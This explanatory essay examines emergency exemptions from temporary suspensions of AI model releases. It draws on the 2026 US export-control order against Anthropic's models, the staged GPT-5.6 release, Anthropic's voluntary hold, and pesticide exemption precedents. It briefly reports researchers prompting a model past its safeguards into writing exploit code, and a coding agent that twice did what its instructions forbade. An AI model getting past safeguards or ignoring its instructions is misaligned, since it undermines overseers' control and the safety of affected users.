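# Emergency exemptions from a temporary suspension of AI model releases

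## What a release suspension is and why urgent cases arise

A release suspension is a temporary bar on putting certain AI models into use. A government can impose one by law or order, and a company can impose one on itself. Suspensions usually cover frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability available at the time, and are usually meant to allow time to test a model or repair its safeguards. An emergency exemption permits one release, or one use, while the suspension stays in force for everything else.

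In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, to withdraw two of its most capable models from all customers. In November Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models on its own initiative. Either kind of suspension raises the question of whether anyone should still get the model, and on what grounds. Regulators of medicines and pesticides have handled requests for exemptions for decades, but there is very little precedent for AI, and even the word "release" covers several different acts.

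### Four ways to put a model to use

In a general release, the developer makes a model available to the public or to any paying customer. The model normally stays on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests through a website or a programming interface. In a restricted release, only named, vetted users get access. A developer can release one model both ways, as Anthropic did in June 2026, according to Perez (2026) in *The Law of Stop*. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got the same model as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers (filters that sort incoming requests) that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. An order to suspend "the model" could therefore mean the public version, the restricted version or both.

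According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can still monitor and limit usage, revoke access, update the safeguards, or shut the model down after release. The developer loses these powers over any copy that someone else has downloaded.

Publishing a model's weights allows that kind of download. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with the weight files and enough hardware can run the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Built-in safeguards are a weak substitute for control. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated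 the best available methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Their framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and the developer suspends release of models in the red zone. If a developer publishes the weights and then finds that the model belongs in the red zone, a suspension cannot undo the release.

The fourth way is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal use is no milder than external use, since employees often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and such a system may read the company's code or launch training runs. Rules that begin at release can miss it. Kwon and Casper find that enforcement under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress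 in September 2025, applies only to systems released externally. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), treats release and internal use separately. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Internal use has its own reporting duty. A suspension that borrowed this definition would still let the developer's staff and outside testers use the model. It might also let the developer run the model for, say, a hospital with a compromised network and hand over the results without a release, so some urgent needs may not require an exemption.

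### Suspension, pause and ban

A suspension of releases does not stop training, though news coverage of Anthropic's decisions in late 2026 confused the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited internal use of one frontier model while testing continued. The six weeks in Johnson's headline refer to a different decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Lotz also describes an experimental 14-day wait, which applies only to using a new model for research that would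 make later models more capable.

The difference between delaying training and suspending releases matters for urgent cases. A suspension withholds a finished model whose abilities people may already know, perhaps because they used it recently, so they can say that it would help them today. Nobody can say this of a model whose training has been delayed, because it does not exist yet.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer finds dangerous capabilities in a model, developers together stop four activities: developing that model and similar ones, deploying them, giving access to similar models already in use, and publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett consider it inconsistent to stop developing a model while still deploying it. Suspending deployment while continuing development is coherent, and Amodei takes this position. He writes in *We Must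 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although slowing it is necessary.

A permanent ban has no built-in end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that some writers would never permit certain levels of capability, which implies an agreement with no condition for relaxing it. A suspension with a fixed time limit is the opposite extreme. *What's in a Pause?*, a 2023 contribution to an online debate on the subject, favours an option between the two, an indefinite moratorium that could be relaxed once experts agree that a type of system is safe enough. An exemption is the only way to get access to a model under a ban, but a suspension leaves the option of waiting, so an applicant has to explain why they cannot wait.

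### Exemption, exclusion and early ending

An exclusion is a class of models or uses that the suspension does not cover. For example, the moratorium in *What's in a Pause?* would exclude existing systems, academic research on them, and safety research that does not involve building dangerous systems. Excluded work needs no permission or individual review. An exemption allows something the suspension does cover, and a decision-maker has to grant it.

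If a suspension excludes biomedical research, a laboratory working on a vaccine gets the model at once, but so does anyone else who can describe their work as biomedical research. If the suspension offers an exemption instead, the laboratory has to apply and wait, but somebody checks its application. Exclusions suit needs that legislators can foresee and describe in advance, and they can rarely do this for emergencies. Legislators can also create exclusions unintentionally, as with the internal-use gaps that Kwon and Casper describe.

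Ending a suspension early differs from granting an exemption because it lifts the limit for everyone. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for the test that loosens a limit for all parties, and such a condition should ideally track whether the underlying risk has fallen. An exemption can be justified even when the risk has not changed, because one need outweighs it. An exemption also differs from the right of withdrawal "in extraordinary circumstances" that Finke recommends for a treaty on AI. Withdrawal releases one state from all its obligations, and Finke suggests four months' notice, which is too slow for most emergencies. Without a procedure for exemptions, a government facing one urgent request must either refuse it or lift the suspension for every user.

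### The urgent cases

The most obvious applicants are defenders of computer systems. Someone who learns of a flaw in widely used software has to fix it before others who know of it exploit it, and a strong model can speed up both the repair and the search for related flaws. But the ability defenders urgently need can also be used to break in, which is the risk the suspension is meant to contain. Defenders may also overstate their need for the suspended model in particular. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found in the demonstration behind the order. That is a reasonable argument against a suspension but a poor one for an exemption, because defenders could use those other models instead.

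A disease outbreak raises a similar problem but develops more slowly. Perez describes Anthropic's Mythos-class models as strong enough at reasoning about biology and chemistry to be valuable to drug developers and dangerous in the wrong hands. A general release would do little for an outbreak team if the public version, like Fable 5, sent biology questions to a weaker model. The team would need a restricted release with some safeguards lifted. How much time this would save is uncertain, because much of the work of developing a treatment is laboratory work and clinical trials, which a better model may not shorten.

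An urgent case can also arise when a developer discovers that a model in daily use gives dangerous advice or is easy to subvert. The best remedy may be a safer successor, but the suspension would block its release and keep the faulty model in service. Whether a retrained version of the old model is also blocked depends on how the suspension defines a new model. Under the Californian law in AGORA, a developer must publish a safety report before deploying either a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A suspension with the same wording would also cover a thoroughly retrained model. Sometimes the developer can add safeguards around the existing model instead. Anthropic, for example, returned Fable 5 to service after training a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The case for an exemption is stronger for a hosted model than for published weights,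 because the host can switch every user to the replacement. With published weights, as Tse and colleagues observe, a correction works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it.

Users who depend on a withdrawn model need permission to keep using it. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would restrict access to deployed models, and two days before the June suspension Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted Amodei's view that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed". Reversing a release can hurt people who had no part in the decision. The number of users is a poor measure of how much they depend on a model. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but Fable 5 had been public for three days and the company's other models stayed available. A clinic whose procedures had depended on one model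 for a year would have a much stronger claim to an exemption.

The last case is a claim of national security. The US government made such a claim in June to withhold a model, but an agency could equally make one to obtain a model, for instance to defend military networks during an attack. By Anthropic's account, the government did not give specific details of its concern in its letter. An agency seeking an exemption on secret grounds would likewise leave the decision-maker with a serious claim and little evidence to test it against. Some security concerns also develop too slowly to be emergencies. Finke imagines a state outside a treaty acquiring enough chips to catch up with the treaty's members. That would take months and affect every model, so it is a reason to reconsider the whole suspension.

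### Two ways to be wrong

An exemption rule can fail by refusing a real emergency or by admitting a false one. Perez describes similar failures with an escalator's emergency stop button. In February 2026, riders at a Massachusetts station passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the button. He later died. Pressing the button without cause can also injure riders. Alaga and Schuett face the same difficulty when they ask how dangerous a model must be before developers pause. They want a very high threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing dangerous models. They do not settle how to balance these aims.

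With the same evidence, a stricter test accepts fewer impostors but rejects more people in genuine need, and a looser test does the reverse. Better evidence would reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, which an applicant in an emergency lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the general problem of having to decide about a technology before strong evidence exists, and an emergency makes the dilemma worse.

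The consequences of a mistake also depend on the kind of release. A developer can cut off a false claimant's hosted access, though harm may already have occurred. It cannot recall published weights. A doubtful claim might therefore justify hosted access but not publication of the weights. Refusing an exemption can also do irreversible harm to the patients or hospital that needed it.

Shortening a suspension reduces the number of emergencies that cannot wait for it to end, but the size of the reduction depends on how quickly help is needed. Suppose emergencies arrive at a steady rate during a suspension of *T* days, and in each one the model is useful only if it arrives within *w* days. Waiting then works only for emergencies that begin in the last *w* days, so the number for which it fails is proportional to *T* − *w*. If help is needed within 14 days, cutting the suspension from 90 days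 to 30 shortens the period in which waiting fails from 76 days to 16, a fall of nearly four-fifths. If help is needed within three days, as it may be for a software flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the same cut shortens the period from 87 days to 27, so almost a third of it remains. Waiting works for every emergency only if the suspension lasts no longer than *w* days, and a three-day suspension would leave almost no time to test anything.

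Shortening a suspension does even less for people who lose a model they already use, because their difficulties start on the first day. A suspension that ends only when a condition is met also cannot be shortened just by picking an earlier date. Anthropic's pause on general release was to last until its classifiers improved, and ending it sooner would have meant releasing more capable models with classifiers the company considered inadequate.

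## How exceptions were made when AI models were held back in 2026

Developers withheld finished frontier models from most people three times in 2026. In June, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In the autumn, Anthropic voluntarily held back newer models. Nobody set up a procedure for urgent requests in any of these cases, but some organisations still got access to a restricted model. The terms of that access are the closest precedent AI has for an emergency exemption.

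### The directive of June 12

Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere. US export rules also count releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

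Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Reuters saw a copy and reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Dawn ran the report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick named a kind of risk that export law recognises but apparently did not give the evidence for it.

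The evidence seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, into writing code showing how to exploit one. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Reuters quoted a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

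Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, and Axios, which Perez cites, reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Reuters reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not.

The bar on foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off Americans abroad and left foreign nationals in the United States connected. Many customers also reached Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Any mistake carried criminal penalties, so the only sure way to keep foreign nationals out was to shut off access for all users.

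A narrower order would have needed fewer exceptions. One of the two legal grounds in the letter concerns diversion to military intelligence users in particular countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The argument has some force because the Commerce Department had long advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given the department the power to regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

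In principle, the directive allowed exemptions, because a company that needs a licence can apply for one, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review such applications. But Anthropic had to obtain the licence, and a company cannot sensibly apply on behalf of each foreign user of a consumer product. Press accounts describe a negotiation instead. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, Lutnick held regular calls with the company, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

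### The letter of June 26

Two weeks after the directive, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He kept the controls but removed the licence requirement for a list of recipients of one model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his reason, that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it.

Annex A listed the exempt organisations. Semafor counts more than 100 US institutions on it, including major companies and government agencies, and Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The annex only partly restored Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only scheme for cyber-defenders. About 200 firms had had access to Mythos through the scheme, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Foreign partners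 had to wait for access. Semafor had earlier reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the entities in the annex "and their foreign national employees". Including these employees solved the problem that had caused the shutdown, because Anthropic could not establish each user's nationality but could establish which organisation held an account. A separate clause covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who had also lost access. The text that Semafor and Axios quote from this part of the letter does not limit what an organisation could use the model for, or for how long.

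In return, Lutnick recorded a promise by Anthropic to cooperate with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* notes that he did not elaborate. Four days later Anthropic published commitments that may be what he meant. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they could run their own tests before broad release. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), to set aside computing power for government testing, and to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. These commitments apply to Anthropic and do not cover what the organisations in the annex, which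 benefited from the exemption, would do with Mythos 5.

Lutnick could also take the concession back. He reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of entities "at any time". Neither Axios nor Semafor mentions a notice period or a duty to give reasons. Organisations on the list therefore had little assurance of continued access, which made it risky for a hospital or power company to rebuild its defences around the model.

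The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged and gave no reason. Wingrove and Metz infer that the government remained wary of making the underlying technology broadly available, even with the limits Anthropic had added. Mythos 5 could return first, despite having fewer safeguards, because its main protection is the choice of users, which a list of approved organisations can supply. Fable 5 relies mainly on its classifiers, and the Amazon researchers had found a way past them. Approving users one organisation at a time would have turned Fable 5 into another restricted release, so its return probably had to wait for a technical repair.

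The June 26 letter resembled an emergency exemption because it let some users in while the suspension continued for the rest, but Lutnick based it on the risk of diversion, the safeguards and the trustworthiness of the recipients. The published extracts don't show that an organisation had to have an urgent need, or that one with an urgent need could get access without already being trusted. The letter also came eleven days too late for a defender who needed help within three days of losing the model.

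### The end of the controls

On June 30 the government lifted the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that, according to the company, blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests still go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

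The classifier added less safety than the 99% figure suggests. Anthropic had objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and its tests showed that several less capable ones could, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model the company tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, anyone blocked by the new classifier could get the same help from another model. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which hinders ordinary programmers. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on a finding that had cost it more than two weeks of sales, although the CAISI assessment gives some outside support to the company's view of the safeguards.

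Lifting the controls ended the suspension early for everyone, so it was not an exemption. Officials had told Anthropic that the restrictions would be lifted once it had addressed the government's security concerns, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz. There was no published test for whether it had done so.

As a remedy, Anthropic proposes a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first two measures. A government could use such a scale to decide when a flaw justifies a suspension, but not which users should keep access during one, because it doesn't measure how much they need the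 model.

### GPT-5.6 and Executive Order 14,409

On June 24, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI released the preview on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had released the model more widely by July 9, according to a Guardian report that Perez cites.

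It is unclear how much the government controlled the list of partners. Altman, Semafor and Bloomberg all referred to government approval, which would give the government a veto. OpenAI's public announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes, describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which need not imply a veto.

OpenAI's legal position differed from Anthropic's. Perez attributes the government's leverage over OpenAI to voluntary testing agreements from August 2024 and says the company complied under protest. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step, and Axios reports the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

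The staged release did less damage than the June 12 directive because nobody was yet relying on GPT-5.6. Customers outside the preview had to wait but kept every tool they had. Unlike the annex, however, approving customers one by one requires the government to review each of them, so the queue grows with demand. This is manageable for a small preview, but if thousands of hospitals and utilities applied during an attack, the approvals would take longer than many of the emergencies.

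Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed on June 2, does not authorise either episode. It directs federal agencies to create a voluntary framework in which developers can show frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. It also calls for a formal process to assess the cyber capabilities of models, which Axios reported was due in August. Under section 3(c), which Perez quotes, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. The order's only hard enforcement provision, in section 4, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. That provision punishes misuse after the fact and does not apply to a model's release.

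Section 3(c) states that the order creates no licensing power, but it does not bar the government from using other powers. Ten days after the president signed the order, which relies on cooperation, Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway. In practice, then, the voluntary framework is backed by the threat of export controls. It still has no exemptions, because it suspends nothing. A developer that declines to take part has no rule to be exempted from unless it receives a letter imposing export controls.

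### Anthropic's voluntary hold

Anthropic's November hold on the general release of a new model was to last until its misuse classifiers improved. No government required the hold. The company's latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, had come out on November 9 and stayed on sale, so customers kept the tools they already had.

Amodei wrote of *general* release, so on its face the hold allows restricted releases to vetted users like those in Project Glasswing. Anthropic could therefore choose to give a held model to an outbreak team without making an exception to its own policy, but Amodei's announcement names no person to ask and sets no standard for the decision. A company deciding for itself can move faster than a government department, perhaps within hours. It can also refuse without explaining, and it has an interest in which customers it helps.

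Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports a written exception that lets alignment, security and safety work use the new model from the first day. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

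This exception is an exclusion rather than an exemption, because no one has to ask for it. If the company finds a serious hole in its own security during the 14 days, its engineers can use the strongest model at once. But someone must still decide which projects count as safety work, and safety work overlaps with capability work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, but it also makes the model more useful. An automated system for running safety experiments could, with few changes, run capability experiments.

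On his blog Tech Trenches, a software engineer objects that Anthropic draws this line itself. He grants that Amodei's essay raises the possibility of an outside evaluator judging what falls on each side, but points out that Amodei promises no check on the 14 days and no log, public or private, of the jobs that used the new model. He compares the rule to the written instructions he gives his own coding agents, one of which twice did what the instructions forbade in capital letters.

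Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the testing organisations METR and SecureBio, what Johnson quotes as "employee-like access", which could in principle let them partly check how staff classify their work. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, praises the commitment but concludes that AI companies are not giving the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants a law that would make frontier developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. In the passage reproduced in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, an agency could lengthen that wait substantially at its discretion, but the passage contains no power to shorten or waive it.

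Whether the classification matters much depends on how much the wait achieves. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks it achieves almost nothing. He supposes that self-improvement, once it takes off, needs six more generations of Claude models to finish; at 14 days each, the waits would add up to 84 days. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, is less dismissive. His group estimates from its model that a 14-day wait, applied throughout such a take-off, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a 60-to-90-day wait, the medians are about two months and three and a half to five months. The distributions are very wide, but on these medians a mistake in classification probably matters little under the present rule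 and would matter much more under the law Amodei proposes. A longer wait would also give staff a stronger reason to describe their projects as safety work.

### What an applicant would have lacked

If a hospital group outside Project Glasswing had found intruders in its network on June 15 and believed that Mythos 5 could help remove them, it could not have found out what it had to prove to get access. The June 12 directive remains unpublished, according to Perez, and the public knows the contents of the June 26 letter only from journalists who saw copies. The extracts do not define "trusted partners" or "appropriate safeguards". Axios could not establish how Anthropic had met the government's concerns, so Anthropic's experience gave later applicants little guidance either.

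Amodei wants any government power to block releases to follow a "well-defined administrative process", but Lifland answers that contested judgement calls are hard to avoid while the science of risk assessment is so immature. This argument is persuasive about the danger a model poses but less so about an applicant's need, since investigators can often establish whether intruders are inside a network, or whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, without settling how dangerous the model is.

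The hospital group would also have had nowhere to apply. The names in Annex A came out of talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, and an organisation that neither side had in mind had no part in those talks. Semafor found that many users, including foreign governments and companies, did not know when they would regain access. European officials complained that they now depended on decisions made in Washington.

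The government also had no deadline. A Commerce Department spokesman pointed to how much it had done "in just two weeks", which was quick by the standards of federal rulemaking. But that speed depended on a cabinet secretary's attention and a company with the staff to negotiate every day, and a regional hospital has neither. The permission also had no expiry date, though Lutnick could change it, so the organisations on the list could not plan for its end and the government had no set date for reviewing whether they still needed it.

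Review was the weakest part of the process. Kessler told Congress that an "is-informed" letter does not need sign-off from the departments that examine licence applications, and that nobody had carried out an interagency review of this one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies rather than rules that apply to everyone. The customer with Canadian employees showed that a lawsuit was possible, but the government lifted the controls after 18 days, and few courts decide a contested case about statutory authority that fast. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, would have involved a judge from the start. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to halt a model only if the model was about to kill or seriously injure more than 50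 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The June directive had no such published threshold. The blog's account mentions no test for letting someone use a model after a court has halted it.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), from the same month as Anthropic's hold, proposes a waiting period with an emergency procedure. A developer could not use a new model internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after filing a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version of the model early, solely to respond to a specific incident, and a standards body or the legislature would later confirm or revoke that decision. The proposal's example is a harmful model that is already doing damage when the developer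 finishes training a patched one that could counter it.

This differs from the June 26 letter on most of the important points. The permission is tied to an incident rather than a list of trusted organisations, it covers one version of one model, and someone other than the person who granted it must review it afterwards. It does not specify how quickly the auditor must answer or how much evidence of the incident is enough. It also covers only what a developer may do with its own model, so the hospital group would still have to persuade the developer to act on its behalf.

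## What counts as an emergency

Pesticide regulators have written definitions of an emergency. Their situation resembles a release suspension because a product normally stays off the market until it passes a review, and someone with an urgent problem asks to use it sooner. Their records also show what happens to a definition after thousands of applicants have relied on it. International law applies a much stricter test to governments that break an obligation to another state during a crisis.

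### The American definition

In the United States, a company generally cannot sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it for each use. Section 18 of the main pesticide law, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), lets EPA exempt state and federal agencies from the law if it finds that "emergency conditions exist" (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 166.1 Purpose and organization*). Farmers report a pest they cannot control, and their state's pesticide agency applies to EPA for the exemption.

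The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 166.3 Definitions* describes an emergency condition as an "urgent, non-routine situation" that requires a pesticide. The condition exists only if no registered pesticide is effective against the pest and no feasible alternative practice gives adequate control. The situation must also involve an invasive species, a significant economic loss, or a significant risk to human health, the environment or threatened species.

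EPA sets numerical thresholds only for economic loss. Growers must expect to lose at least 20% of their yield, 20% of their gross revenue or 50% of their net revenue, despite their best efforts. Where those measures do not fit, EPA can accept a loss that would threaten the long-term viability of the business. Insects cost every farmer something every year, so without a threshold any farmer could claim an emergency.

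The definition of an emergency includes an "expected outbreak", so an emergency can be foreseen. EPA staff judge whether the emergency is real and assess the pesticide's risks to consumers, workers and wildlife. EPA's *Pesticide Emergency Exemptions* lists four kinds of exemption. Most requests are for *specific* exemptions, which avert economic or environmental harm and last up to a year. *Public health* exemptions also last up to a year, and *quarantine* exemptions, which target invasive pests, last up to three years.

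The fourth kind, the *crisis* exemption, is for cases that cannot wait for EPA's decision. A governor or the head of a state or federal agency can issue one and allow the pesticide's use for up to 15 days. If the agency has also filed a full request, the use can continue until EPA rules on that request. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 166.40 Authorization*, EPA must first confirm verbally that it has no objection and, for food crops, that it can set a limit on residues in time. The emergency must also be "unpredictable", so an expected outbreak can support a specific exemption but not a crisis one.

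### Emergencies that return every year

In 1985 EPA explained that a chronic or continually occurring problem is not an "urgent, non-routine situation". It goes further in its training materials, describing an emergency as an unforeseen change, which is hard to reconcile with the "expected outbreak" in the regulation. It also warns there against using exemptions as "revenue enhancement" for growers who knew the risks of farming. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Petition for Rulemaking to Limit Specific Emergency Exemptions to Two Years* (2020) quotes these statements and contrasts them with EPA's record.

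EPA has a poor record of keeping emergency pesticide exemptions temporary. In 1981 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, took a random sample of 167 exemptions. EPA had approved 45 of them for at least two consecutive years and 15 for at least three. In fiscal year 1990, states made 66 requests for uses that had already been exempt for more than three years, and EPA denied one. A House subcommittee found in 1992 that peanut growers had used the fungicide Botran under emergency exemptions for 14 years.

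The best-known recent case is sulfoxaflor, an insecticide that EPA considers very highly toxic to bees. EPA has granted exemptions for it since 2012, mainly against the tarnished plant bug on cotton and the sugarcane aphid on sorghum. The Center for Biological Diversity (2018), a conservation group, counted 78 exemptions covering more than 17.5 million acres and noted that the plant bug had troubled cotton growers for at least a decade. According to the group's *Trump EPA OKs 'Emergency' Use of Bee-killing Pesticide on 13.9 Million Acres* (2019), ten of the 11 states approved that June had received exemptions for at least four consecutive years.

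EPA defended itself in a *Statement on Sulfoxaflor Section 18 Emergency Exemptions* (2019). It said that the pests were spreading devastatingly, that some had become resistant to older chemicals, and that some alternative treatments needed more than ten applications. It also said that its exemptions require the same safety findings as ordinary registration, and that states had not used all the acres they asked for. This is a fair answer on whether the harm was serious and whether growers had other options. It is weaker on whether the situation was non-routine, because resistance can turn an old pest into a new problem, but not one that is still new in its fourth or sixth year.

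The safety claim is also open to doubt. The same House subcommittee thought the data requirements for exemptions were much less rigorous than those for registration. An audit by the EPA Office of Inspector General (2018) found that the agency had no measures to show whether the exemption process protected health and the environment. EPA accepted all eight of the audit's recommendations.

Growers complained instead about a change in the law. Farm Progress (2017) reported that EPA had cancelled sulfoxaflor's registration after a court ruling in 2015, and states then had to seek exemptions for a product their farmers had already been using. Losing a product is a real hardship, but if it counts as an emergency in itself, every withdrawal creates grounds for its own reversal. Users who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could have made the same argument. EPA registered sulfoxaflor for cotton and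 sorghum in July 2019, so growers no longer needed exemptions.

The petition gives similar figures for other products. All 170 exemptions for the insecticide bifenthrin between 2010 and mid-2019 were for "emergencies" that lasted at least three years, and 163 of them were for emergencies that lasted at least six. An opponent of the practice chose these examples, so they do not show how common repeated exemptions are across all pesticides. But EPA also allows for repeated exemptions. *Pesticides; Emergency Exemption Process Revisions* (2006) gave applicants a simple way to certify that last year's emergency still exists if, among other conditions, it could reasonably have been expected to last more than a year.

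### Article 53 and the banned seeds

The European Union has a shorter definition. Article 53 of Regulation 1107/2009 lets a member state authorise a pesticide for up to 120 days "in special circumstances", for limited and controlled use, when a danger "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means". The regulation does not define "special circumstances" or set a threshold for the loss. Each government decides for itself, then informs the others and the European Commission.

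Governments have used this power heavily. In *Emergency Authorization Protocols and Related Public Consultation*, a presentation for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), Streissl (2025) counts 4,754 emergency authorisations from 2016 to 2023. The annual number rose from 626 in 2017 to 725 in 2022, then fell to 494 in 2023. Repeated authorisations made up 77% of the total.

Carisio, Simon Delso and Tosi (2024), in *Beyond the urgency*, found a much lower repetition rate, 37%, among the 3,173 authorisations of 2017 to 2021. The two figures probably measure different things. Carisio and colleagues count each combination of substance, country, pest and crop as one use, however many years it continues, and governments renewed 37% of those uses. Streissl seems to count authorisations, so a use that continues for six years counts six times. If 37 of every 100 uses ran for three years and the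 rest for one, the repeated uses would account for 111 of 174 authorisations, or 64%. Streissl's longer period also gives uses more time to recur.

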